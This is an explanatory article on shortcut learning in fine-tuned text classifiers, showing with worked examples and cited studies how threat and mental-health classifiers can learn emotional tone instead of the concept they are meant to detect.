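# When a fine-tuned text classifier learns emotional tone instead of the concept it was meant to detect

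## What a fine-tuned classifier learns, and how tone can stand in for meaning

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, for example as spam or not spam, abusive or not, a threat or not. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a model that already has a general command of English and training it further on examples that people have labelled by hand. Fine-tuning is a cheap way to get a fast classifier, but it has a characteristic failure in which the classifier can respond to the tone of a text, such as its anger or distress, when the label is supposed to depend on what the text says.

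Suppose a company wants to detect threats in the messages its staff receive. It defines a threat as an intention to harm someone, stated directly or indirectly. Its classifier flags "I am sick of this company, I hope it burns" but misses "I know when you leave work, and I will be there". The first message is angry but states no intention to harm anyone, while the second is an indirect threat in a calm tone. A classifier that had learned to detect anger would make both mistakes.

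The target concept is what the label is defined to mean, here the stated intention to harm. The defining content is the part of a message that makes the label correct, such as the promise to be there when someone leaves work. Tone is the emotion and style of a message, as distinct from what it says.

### From a text to a score

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out the recipe that such classifiers still follow. BERT is a transformer, a kind of neural network that processes all the words of a text together. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a list of 30,000, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. In the smaller version of the model, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the other tokens to each token's vector, giving more weight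 to the tokens most relevant to it. The vector for "burns" starts out much the same in any sentence, but by the last layer it can reflect that the thing burning is a company and that the writer only hopes it will burn.

Every text begins with a special marker that has no meaning of its own. The marker also has a vector, which attention updates with information from the whole text, so the final vector can serve as a summary.

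Pretraining gives the model's 110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, their starting values before the model is trained on any labelled threats. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, hid 15% of the tokens, and trained the model to guess them from the words on either side. Good guesses depend on grammar, facts and mood. The mood of "she slammed the door, absolutely", for example, makes "delighted" an unlikely next word.

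To turn the summary into a verdict, developers add one small classification layer. It multiplies each number in the summary vector by a weight and adds up the results, once for each label. Two labels need 1,536 weights. What counts is the difference between the two sums. Call it $s$; the probability that the message is a threat is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

so that $s = 0$ means even odds and a large positive $s$ means near certainty.

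Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of the transformer and the classification layer together. The model computes a probability for each message in a small batch, and the training program calculates a penalty, called the loss, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, and shifts it in that direction. Because the transformer changes too, the summary vector comes to emphasise whatever helps to tell the two labels apart. Devlin and colleagues needed three passes through the labelled examples, which took at most an hour on a single specialised processor.

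The design is eight years old and still used, mainly because it is fast. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives its running time as 5 to 50 milliseconds per text, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model that writes out its answer.

### Why any cue that separates the examples will serve

Fine-tuning reduces the average loss over the training set,

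$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the text of a message, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the model and $\ell$ the loss. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, spell out the consequence: a model trained on this pooled average exploits every correlation in the pool, dependable or not. The definition of a threat appears nowhere in the formula. It guided the people who labelled the messages, and only their verdicts reach the model.

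OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes the same point about moderation: a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common. gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as part of its input, so it doesn't have to infer the policy, but it needs more time and computing. OpenAI found that fine-tuned classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better, and it runs small, fast classifiers first to decide what its slower system should examine.

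Whether using anger as a cue lowers the loss depends on how many training messages fall into each of the four combinations of tone and label. The case and the counts here are both invented.

| Cell | Example | Flagged on anger alone? | Training messages | New messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry threat | "You ruined me and I will break your legs for it" | Yes | 450 | 90 |
| Calm threat | "I know when you leave work, and I will be there" | No | 50 | 10 |
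| Angry non-threat | "I am sick of this company, I hope it burns" | Yes | 50 | 90 |
| Calm non-threat | "My order has not arrived, could you check?" | No | 450 | 810 |

A model that detected only anger would classify 900 of the 1,000 training messages correctly. If it gave every angry message a 0.9 probability of being a threat and every calm one 0.1, its average loss would be 0.33, the lowest it could reach, compared with 0.69 for a model that always answers with even odds. A model that recognised stated intentions could reach a lower loss, but the two rules give different results on only 100 training messages. These are the counterexamples, the calm threats and angry non-threats, in which tone and label disagree. Developers usually test a model on labelled messages held back from training. If those come from the same source, they contain the same proportion of counterexamples, so the anger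 detector scores 90% again and the test doesn't expose it.

The general name for this is shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed the term to cover failures that researchers had been describing separately, as "dataset bias" or the "Clever Hans effect". In these failures, a model learns a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In their toy example, a small network told stars from moons by their position in the image, because the training images always put stars at the top right or bottom left. Its performance dropped to random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape.

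A correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, but models differ in whether they use it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) examined ten surface cues that correlate with the labels in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT depended on nine of the cues, and RoBERTa, a successor trained for longer on more text, depended on six. To screen for dependence, they first look at examples where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. For the threat classifier, these are the angry non-threats. If it flags them far more often than calm non-threats, it is probably relying on anger, though Ravuru and Srivastava also edit the cue out before they call the dependence causal.

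### Counting the errors

The last column of the table describes 1,000 new messages, of which 100 are threats. Prevalence, the share of all texts in use that truly have the label, is 10%. The anger detector flags 180 of these messages. Its recall, the share of threats that it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of non-threats that it flags, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are threats, is 90 out of 180, or 50%. The same rule had a precision of 90% on the training messages, and precision fell only because threats are rarer in the new ones. Accuracy doesn't show this problem, because the detector is right about 900 of the 1,000 messages and a program that never flags anything would be right about the same number.

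A classifier outputs a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a message is flagged. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023), a study of abusive-language classifiers, describes how this choice trades false alarms against recall. A moderation team that wants few false alarms sets a high threshold and loses some recall, while a team that wants to catch every case sets a low one and accepts more false alarms. No threshold fixes the anger detector, though, because it gives angry threats and angry non-threats the same score of 0.9. A threshold above 0.9 flags nothing, and one low enough to catch the calm threats flags all 1,000 messages.

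Log-odds are better than probabilities for measuring how strongly a cue affects a prediction, because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, measured in nats, and equal the $s$ of the classification layer. A probability of 0.5 is 0 nats, 0.9 is 2.2, 0.99 is 4.6 and 0.999 is 6.9. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 is slightly larger in log-odds than the step from 0.5 to 0.9, though it is much smaller in probability. Rewriting an angry message in a calm tone moves the anger detector's log-odds from 2.2 to −2.2, a shift of 4.4 nats, regardless of the message's content.

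### Irrelevant cues and insufficient ones

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used such differences in log-odds to trace how a model responds to a cue they had planted, the name of a film actor. They took 24,862 film reviews, put one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model correctly classified 84% of positive test reviews with their original names, but 54% when the researchers swapped in the actor it had seen in negative reviews. With names in 1% of the training reviews, it misclassified every review that carried the misleading name.

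In one version of this test, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the pretrained transformer fixed and trained only the classification layer. Accuracy was 76% on unaltered reviews, 87% when the actor's name pointed to the correct label and 57% when it pointed to the wrong one. So a classifier can learn a shortcut even when the transformer doesn't change, because the pretrained vectors already contain enough information about the name for the last layer to use.

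An actor's name in a film review has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film, so changing the name leaves the correct label the same. Writing style can be just as irrelevant. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of beer reviews in which casual drinkers happen to give high ratings and professional critics, who write formally, give low ones. A model trained on these reviews may mistake a critic's praise for a complaint. The model should clearly ignore cues like these.

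An angry tone can be evidence that a message is a threat. "I'm going to kill you" is probably a joke between friends after a lost card game, but it is more likely to be a threat at the end of a page of abuse, so a moderator who ignored tone would make worse decisions. Nejadgholi and colleagues argue similarly about abuse. Negative emotion is an important sign of it, but offensive jokes and stereotypes can be abusive without it, and a sentence such as "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed" contains a negative word without abusing anyone. They describe an error called false sufficiency, in which a classifier treats a relevant cue as enough by itself to justify the label. They measure it by how poorly the classifier separates abusive from harmless texts that all contain the cue.

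They avoid the common term "spurious correlation" because it suggests that the cue is irrelevant. The term is used loosely. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes spurious correlations as features "useful in the training data but unreliable in general", but also notes a tradition of reserving the term for correlations with no direct causal explanation. Anger fits the first definition well but is an awkward fit for the second.

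Image classifiers make a comparable mistake. Geirhos and colleagues report that standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of elephants, but the networks use it as if it were the whole definition.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express the distinction as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the cue in a text that has both the cue and the label would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to a text that has neither would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" scores high on necessity, because removing it from "the differential will not grow" leaves a sentence that no longer contradicts a claim that the differential compounds over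 time. It scores low on sufficiency, because plenty of sentences contain "not" and contradict nothing.

Anger does not fit neatly into either group. Most angry threats would still be threats if they were worded calmly, so anger's necessity is low on average. But in an ambiguous message, the tone may determine whether the words state an intention.

This makes anger harder to handle than an actor's name. The blunt remedy is to delete the cue from the model's internal representation, and Joshi and colleagues tried it on two cues in MNLI. They repeatedly removed from a fine-tuned RoBERTa's vectors whatever allowed a simple classifier to detect the cue. Accuracy hardly suffered when the cue was a pair of exclamation marks that the researchers had planted and that was irrelevant to the answer. But removing information about the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which does bear on the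 answer, sharply reduced accuracy on the group most exposed to the change, such as pairs that share most of their words although neither follows from the other. Their explanation is that a relevant cue works in combination with others, as "not" does with "good", so deleting it destroys the combination too.

Word overlap is more strongly correlated with its label than anger is with threats, so removing anger might reduce accuracy less overall. But the errors would fall on messages whose words alone leave the intention unclear, which are the ones moderators most need help with.

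## How training data ties tone to the label

People who threaten others are often angry, so even a representative sample of messages would show some correlation between anger and threats. Few training sets are representative, because threats are rare and developers have to search for them. Developers also choose which other messages to contrast with the threats, and write rules for the annotators who label the messages. Any of these steps can strengthen the correlation, or make anger look like far better evidence of a threat than it is.

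### Finding the positives

Random sampling turns up too few examples of a rare label. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse, so 10,000 random tweets might contain only ten examples of the rarest type. They chose 87.5% of their 80,000 tweets at random and the other 12.5% largely for tone. Each tweet in the second group had to score below −0.7 on an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1 and contain at least one offensive word, so a politely worded insult could get in only through the random part of the sample.

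The tweets picked for tone probably supplied much of the abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a version of the dataset with about 8,400 abusive tweets. Even if 3% of the 70,000 random tweets were abusive, they would account for only 2,100 of these. The ten words most strongly associated with abuse in that version were all swear words, slurs or insults.

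Other developers collect examples by topic, which creates a different shortcut in the same way. Wiegand and colleagues studied a widely used dataset whose creators had searched Twitter for terms that tend to attract abuse. The dataset contained many sexist remarks about women in sports broadcasting, so "commentator" and "football" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. The researchers trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the dataset, and one account had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could also do well by learning how those few people write.

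A company that searched its messages for swear words and "kill" to find threats would collect angry ones and miss calm ones such as "I know when you leave work, and I will be there". Active learning, in which a partly trained classifier selects the next texts for people to label, can miss calm threats too if the classifier already relies on anger.

Mental health researchers usually look for examples in forums where distressed people gather. *Deep Learning for Suicide and Depression Identification with Unsupervised Label Correction* (2021) first labelled Reddit posts by forum, marking those in r/SuicideWatch as suicidal and those in r/Depression as depressed, and then corrected the labels automatically. Before the correction, a despairing post in r/SuicideWatch counted as suicidal whether or not its writer had thought of suicide. For *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a collection of Reddit posts about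 crises such as suicide and domestic violence, people labelled each post individually and marked some posts from crisis forums as showing no crisis.

### Choosing the negatives

A cue helps a classifier only if it is less common among the negatives, the texts without the label, than among the positives. Developers often draw negatives at random or from unrelated forums, so most of them are calm. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) contrasted about 116,000 posts from r/SuicideWatch with the same number from r/teenagers. In a second experiment, *Deep Learning for Suicide and Depression Identification with Unsupervised Label Correction* used r/CasualConversation for its "clinically healthy" text. A classifier could probably distinguish most posts on a suicide forum from small talk by detecting distress alone.

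In *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, Hasan and Saquer (2026) compared posts from mental health forums with posts from forums on subjects such as politics, sports and bicycle touring. The mental health posts were about a third longer but contained three times as many pronouns (36.3 per post compared with 11.6), which they attributed to personal and emotional writing. Models trained on these posts reached an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of up to 99.54%.

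Hasan and Saquer treat that score as evidence that the dataset is useful, but it may also mean that the task is too easy. The model still scored 95.96% on an external test using forums absent from the training data. But that test paired r/BPD, r/SocialAnxiety and r/offmychest with r/travel and r/geopolitics, so emotional tone still predicted the label. In their separate dataset on suicidal thoughts, some negatives came from r/socialanxiety and r/bipolar, where distress is common, and the best F1 was lower, at 93.14%. The tasks differ, so the lower score is only a hint that distressed negatives remove an easy cue.

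The threat classifier shows how misleading calm negatives can be. Suppose the company builds a larger training set with 1,000 threats, 900 of them angry, and 1,000 randomly chosen non-threats, 50 of them angry. In use, only 0.2% of messages are threats, but as in training, 90% of threats and 5% of non-threats are angry.

| Cell | Training set | 100,000 messages in use |
|---|---|---|
| Angry threat | 900 | 180 |
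| Calm threat | 100 | 20 |
| Angry non-threat | 50 | 4,990 |
| Calm non-threat | 950 | 94,810 |

A rule that flags every angry message and nothing else classifies 1,850 of the 2,000 training messages correctly (92.5%). In the training data, 900 of the 950 angry messages are threats (94.7%). In use, 180 of the 5,170 angry messages are threats (about 3.5%).

As with the company's smaller training set, the share falls only because threats are rarer in use. Bayes' rule separates this effect from the strength of anger as evidence:

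$$\frac{P(\text{threat}\mid\text{angry})}{P(\text{non-threat}\mid\text{angry})}=\frac{P(\text{angry}\mid\text{threat})}{P(\text{angry}\mid\text{non-threat})}\times\frac{P(\text{threat})}{P(\text{non-threat})}$$

The first fraction on the right is 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18, in both training and use. The second is 1 in the training set and 1/499 in use. Anger is strong evidence of a threat, but far from sufficient, because in use it raises the chance of one from 0.2% to only 3.5%.

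If the search for positives favoured angry messages, the anger rule performs worse than it appears to. If only half of all real threats are angry, then 100 of the 5,090 angry messages in use are threats, or 2.0%, and the rule misses half the threats instead of a tenth.

Angry texts that aren't threats, such as complaints, arguments and accounts of bad days, make up 2.5% of the training set but outnumber all threats by 25 to 1 when the classifier is in use. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that, for abuse classifiers, the equivalent texts include those in which members of marginalised groups describe discrimination against them.

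Some researchers use hard negatives, which are texts that resemble a positive example but lack the defining content. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022), a study of classifiers for individual symptoms of depression, warns that a model trained on negatives that are too easy may only match keywords. Its negatives include posts that mention "sleep" without a complaint such as "can't sleep", and posts that describe a symptom but have "I" changed to "she". However, the study also uses neutral and positive texts from a sentiment dataset as negatives, which again ties low mood to the symptoms.

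### Label rules and the people who apply them

Labeling rules can mention emotion directly. Hasan and Saquer asked two annotators to check a sample of posts, and their rule for a mental disorder covered any post that explicitly mentioned mental illness, a diagnosis or "emotional disturbance". In a related dataset that separates six disorders, the rule described control posts as typically "without clear emotional distress". A miserable post about a divorce by someone with no disorder fits poorly in the control class under either rule. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, but this shows only that they applied the rules consistently. The labels came mostly from the forum and from phrases in which people disclosed a condition, so this check was the main chance to notice that distress and disorder had been conflated.

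The link is more explicit in *CNSocialDepress* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese dataset of 44,178 posts by 233 users of the social network Weibo. Psychology experts marked passages in six categories related to depression. One category is negative emotion, which the guidelines rank as a secondary criterion, less specific than symptoms or medical records. Yet Xu and colleagues also wrote twenty standard explanations for texts without depression-related content, and all twenty mention the absence of negative emotion. Half give it as the reason. According to one, the text shows no negative emotions "and therefore does not involve any depression dimensions".

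These sentences are the answers that Xu and colleagues trained a mid-sized language model to give when it sorts single posts into the six categories, not the labels of the depression classifier itself. The training set paired 2,652 posts that had depression-related content with 2,652 that had none. The second group came from posts by users without depression, after they removed every text with a marked passage, including those marked only for negative emotion. That was reasonable for a model meant partly to find negative emotion, and it makes the twenty sentences true of the posts they describe. But it also removed the natural counterexamples. The experts had marked 514 passages of negative emotion in posts by users without depression, compared with 2,933 in posts by depressed users.

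A classifier could learn the association one step later. The model sorted the posts of 200 more users, and a larger model checked the results and wrote a report on each user. The larger model's instructions included the user's known label and required the report to agree with it, so a report on a user without depression "should not contain extensive mentions of depressive features". Someone who often writes sad posts but is not depressed would get a report that understates the sadness. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on these reports, and it classified test users with 94.4% accuracy. They give no separate score for sad users without depression, so their results don't show whether the model learned to equate sadness with depression.

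Annotators might favour tone even under a careful rule, because a furious message is easier to notice than a calm one such as "I will be there". The evidence for this is thin. In the dataset of Founta and colleagues, about 76% of abusive tweets contain a word from a lexicon of abusive language, compared with 33% to 51% in three datasets whose creators searched more narrowly. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that annotators may detect explicit abuse more readily, or that explicit abuse may simply be more common, but they test neither explanation. Founta and colleagues also required part of their sample to contain an offensive word, which would raise the 76% figure.

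Errors by machine annotators are better documented. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) compared a large language model's labels with human judgements of Bluesky posts. The model often mistook awareness campaigns, messages of support and metaphorical uses of "depressing" or "panic" for disclosures of the writer's own mental health problems. It also missed short or indirect statements of a wish to die. Vocabulary misled the model more than emotion did, but a classifier trained on such labels would learn the same mistakes because they are systematic.

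Clinical notes seldom sound angry or desperate, but labels can also become tied to their style. In *Before the Labels*, Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied ScAN, a dataset of 12,759 hospital notes with marked passages about suicidal thoughts and attempts. Of the 897 passages labelled as present suicidal thoughts, 27.8% contained wording that refers to the past. Style also varied with the part of the note. In discharge summaries, 83.6% of marked passages contained no negation, references to the past or expressions of uncertainty, compared with 49.9% in sections on the history of the present illness.

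Garg and colleagues predict that a classifier trained on these labels would flag old episodes as current ones, and that its performance would differ between sections of the same note. They did not train a classifier, so both predictions are untested. They also criticise a system built on ScAN for merging passages labelled "unsure" with passages labelled negative. About 17% of the "unsure" passages contain expressions of uncertainty, compared with under 2% of the passages about intentional self-harm. A classifier trained on the merged labels could therefore learn to treat hedged wording as a sign that no suicide attempt took place, when the doctor only meant to record doubt.

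### Texts written to order

Developers who cannot find enough positive examples can ask people or a language model to write some. People asked to write examples for a given label often use a formula. Joshi and colleagues describe how workers asked to contradict a sentence tended to negate it, which made "not" a cue for contradiction. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) add in *Competency Problems* that instructions can prime workers to use particular language. They argue that hiring more writers averages out personal habits, but not habits that all the writers share or pick up from the same instructions.

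A language model that receives the same request 1,000 times writes more like one person than like 1,000. This is an extrapolation from human writers, but it is easy to check by reading the output. If the model writes every threat as a furious outburst with exclamation marks, and the non-threats are ordinary customer messages, then a dramatic tone predicts the label perfectly. The style need not be dramatic. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* used a test set of 1,605 posts written by a language model, all of which express suicidal thoughts only implicitly. A training set of that kind would tie the label to hints instead of outbursts. To reduce priming, Gardner and colleagues suggest giving writers images instead of text, or random words they must include.

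### How much information tone should carry

Gardner and colleagues defend a strict standard for such datasets. In what they call a competency problem, no single feature of a text carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every feature $x_i$. Their example is the word "amazing". Most film reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it could be sarcastic or follow a "not". The meaning lies in how the words combine, so a dataset that tests understanding should make each one useless by itself. By this standard, half of the angry messages in the training set should be threats, instead of 94.7%.

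They model biased collection as a process of rejection. Imagine a balanced supply of texts, from which the collector discards some of those that have the feature and the "wrong" label. If the probability of discarding such a text is $r$, then for every positive text with the feature, $1-r$ negative ones remain, and the share of positives is

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The company's training set corresponds to an $r$ of 0.944, as if someone had started with 900 angry non-threats and thrown away 850.

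Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of texts. More data even makes a mild bias easier to detect. With an $r$ of 0.1, the share is 52.6%, which is indistinguishable from chance in 100 texts but more than five standard errors from 50% in 10,000.

Models respond to such weak correlations. Gardner and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI, by how strongly the data tied them to a label. They gave a fine-tuned model one word at a time with no other text. The model assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to it than for the 50 words least tied to it. The researchers acknowledge that single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

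The objection is that correlations of this kind are normal in language. *Informativeness and Invariance* shows that even in a toy language of short reviews such as "the pizza was amazing", the adjective and the negation both become uninformative only if positive and negative reviews each use negation exactly half the time. Real data will almost never meet that condition for every word. The paper recommends focusing on features that predict the label but could be changed without changing it. "Pizza" is such a feature if the reviewers happen to like pizza, but "amazing" is not.

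Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing can work even in principle. For example, a training set might contain four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears equally often with each label, but a model can memorise the word pairs and then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but the model could then learn nothing about negation from the four texts.

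Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that readers need default assumptions when context is missing. An angry tone can supply such an assumption for an ambiguous message like "You'll regret this". Joshi and colleagues argue that a feature can correlate with a label both because of how people collected the data and because the feature affects what the text means.

Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for someone who only wants to sort film reviews, but they want to remove it when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language. A threat detector is a practical tool, so it can use anger, but it should weight anger by how strongly it predicts threats in the messages the detector will process. In the worked example, knowing only that a message is angry should raise the log-odds of a threat from −6.2 to −3.3, an increase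 of 2.9 nats (the natural logarithm of 18), which still leaves a threat unlikely. Once the wording makes clear whether the writer intends harm, the tone should make no difference to the label.

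## Why fine-tuning picks up tone before the defining content

An anger detector would score well on the company's training data, but a real threat detector would score slightly better. Fine-tuning can still pick up tone first because it makes many small adjustments to a model that already detects some properties of a text more easily than others, and anger is probably one of the easy ones. Tone would be a minor problem if fine-tuning instead compared finished rules and kept the best one.

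### Predictive cues and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the company's first training set, anger has a predictivity of 90% and a stated intention has a predictivity of 100%, so if the model relies mainly on anger, the reason must be that anger is easier to extract.

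In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen found that a network can rely more on an easy cue than on a more predictive one. They trained a small network on strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits carried an easy cue, which a single weighted sum can detect, and the other 16 carried a hard cue that depends on how the digits combine, so no weighted sum can detect it. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy cue's match rate from 50% to 100%. The network relied on the hard cue when the easy one was nearly useless, but when the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard cue.

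They also trained image classifiers on pictures in which color and shape both predicted the label perfectly. After training, a simple decoder could recover color almost perfectly from the network's internal vectors, but it recovered shape much less well, and in some layers less well than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the decoder recovered shape better than texture. In an untrained network, color was also the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. A threat classifier starts from a pretrained language model, so fine-tuning probably favors the properties that this model already represents most clearly.

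Hermann and colleagues changed availability by making one cue's signal larger in the input. When two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. When a cue that was right 85% of the time had a signal 64 times as large as that of a cue that was right 90% of the time, networks relied on the less accurate cue more than a statistically ideal classifier would. An ideal classifier is the right comparison because a cue like anger deserves some weight. In pictures, the color of a large circle also overrode the more predictive color of a small square.

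How well a feature predicts the label and how easily a model learns it (its availability) are partly related. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the correct label. Favoring angry messages when searching for positive examples could therefore make anger both more predictive and easier to learn.

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions even when more complex ones fit the data as well or better, a general tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gives an extreme example in which one simple cue and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all 249 complex cues did not reduce the network's accuracy, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. Networks were able to use complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy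 when trained on the same number of examples from similar datasets with the simple cue removed.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Researchers can easily say which of two digit patterns is simpler, but they have no agreed way to measure whether anger is simpler than an intention to harm.

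### Why tone is easy to extract

Tone may be easy to learn partly because it usually runs through a whole message. In "You ruined me and I will break your legs for it", the accusation, the violent verb and the blunt phrasing all convey anger, and the message would still sound angry without any one of them. But the stated intention to harm someone depends on "I will". Changing those words to "I would never" removes the intention and leaves nearly all of the angry words in place. A page-long complaint may contain dozens of angry words and a single threatening clause.

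Pretraining may be another reason fine-tuned classifiers pick up tone first. When a model learns to guess hidden words, the mood of a text helps with more of the guesses than knowing who intends to harm whom. This is a plausible argument rather than a measured result, but researchers have tested the link between the features a pretrained model represents and those it uses after fine-tuning.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha et al., 2021) starts from a case where fine-tuning produced a classifier that didn't use the information it needed, although the pretrained model had it. Earlier researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with more than 90% accuracy. Yet a fine-tuned BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words.

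They argue that a feature's influence depends on how extractable it is after pretraining and on the evidence in the fine-tuning data. They measured extractability by training a classifier to detect the feature and calculating how many bits it would take to transmit the correct answers with the classifier's help. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately needs few bits.

They then fine-tuned several language models, including BERT and GPT-2, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In each of 20 datasets, a surface cue, such as "no" or "not", accompanied the grammatical sentences. The easier the grammatical rule was to extract relative to the cue, the less evidence against the cue the models needed before they used the rule.

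A simpler experiment used sequences of numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the cue. When the label depended on the presence of the number 1, which is equally easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples contained the cue without the label. It kept making errors when the label depended on whether the first and last numbers matched, even with a large share of examples that contradicted the cue. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found the same kind of bias in models trained with rewards instead of labels.

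None of these cues was emotional, but Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested sentiment, which is closer to emotional tone, in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave two versions of GPT-3, a large OpenAI language model, 16 labeled examples in a prompt, without changing the model's parameters. In one test, the examples labeled 1 were positive film reviews and those labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. The researchers then tried texts where the two conflicted, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions generally labeled texts by sentiment rather than topic, and they also favored sentiment over cues such as length and final punctuation. The version trained to follow instructions kept using sentiment even when the researchers instructed it to use punctuation and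 included examples that ruled sentiment out.

That suggests positive and negative feeling are prominent in what such models learn from pretraining. But when Si and colleagues repeated the test with toxic comments, they found no clear preference between toxicity and cues such as the comment's length or the group it mentioned. Toxicity is closer to threats than a film review's sentiment is, so we can't assume that every emotional or hostile quality dominates. Learning from a prompt may also differ from fine-tuning.

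### A worked example with two cues

A classifier with only two inputs shows how a difference in size turns into a mistake. Let the first input stand for tone, positive for angry and negative for calm, and the second for content, positive if the message states an intention to harm and negative if it doesn't. Suppose tone has size 3 and content has size 1. An angry threat is then (3, 1) and a calm non-threat is (−3, −1). The score is

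$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

with no intercept, meaning no constant added to the sum. A positive score flags the message.

Suppose the training set contains only angry threats and calm non-threats. Either input alone predicts the label perfectly, and countless pairs of weights separate the two groups. A standard way to choose among them is the maximum-margin rule, which takes the smallest weights that give every training message a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. Here that means minimizing $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ while keeping $3w_1 + w_2 \geq 1$. The solution points in the same direction as the training messages:

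$$(w_1, w_2) = \frac{(3, 1)}{3^2 + 1^2} = (0.3,\ 0.1)$$

| Message | Inputs | Contribution of tone | Contribution of content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry threat | (3, 1) | +0.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Calm threat | (−3, 1) | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Angry non-threat | (3, −1) | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Calm non-threat | (−3, −1) | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The classifier flags the angry text that isn't a threat and misses the calm threat. The tone input is three times as large as the content input, but it contributes nine times as much to the score because its weight is also three times as large.

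Ordinary training leads to the same ratio. If both weights start at zero, each training message shifts them in proportion to its inputs, and both kinds of message push in the direction (3, 1). Tone's weight therefore stays three times as large as content's as both grow, and longer training only raises the probability the classifier gives to the wrong answer. When an angry threat scores 5 nats, an angry non-threat scores 4, which is a 98% probability of being a threat. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves a more general version, in which a maximum-margin linear classifier uses a correlated but irrelevant feature even though the right one would be enough.

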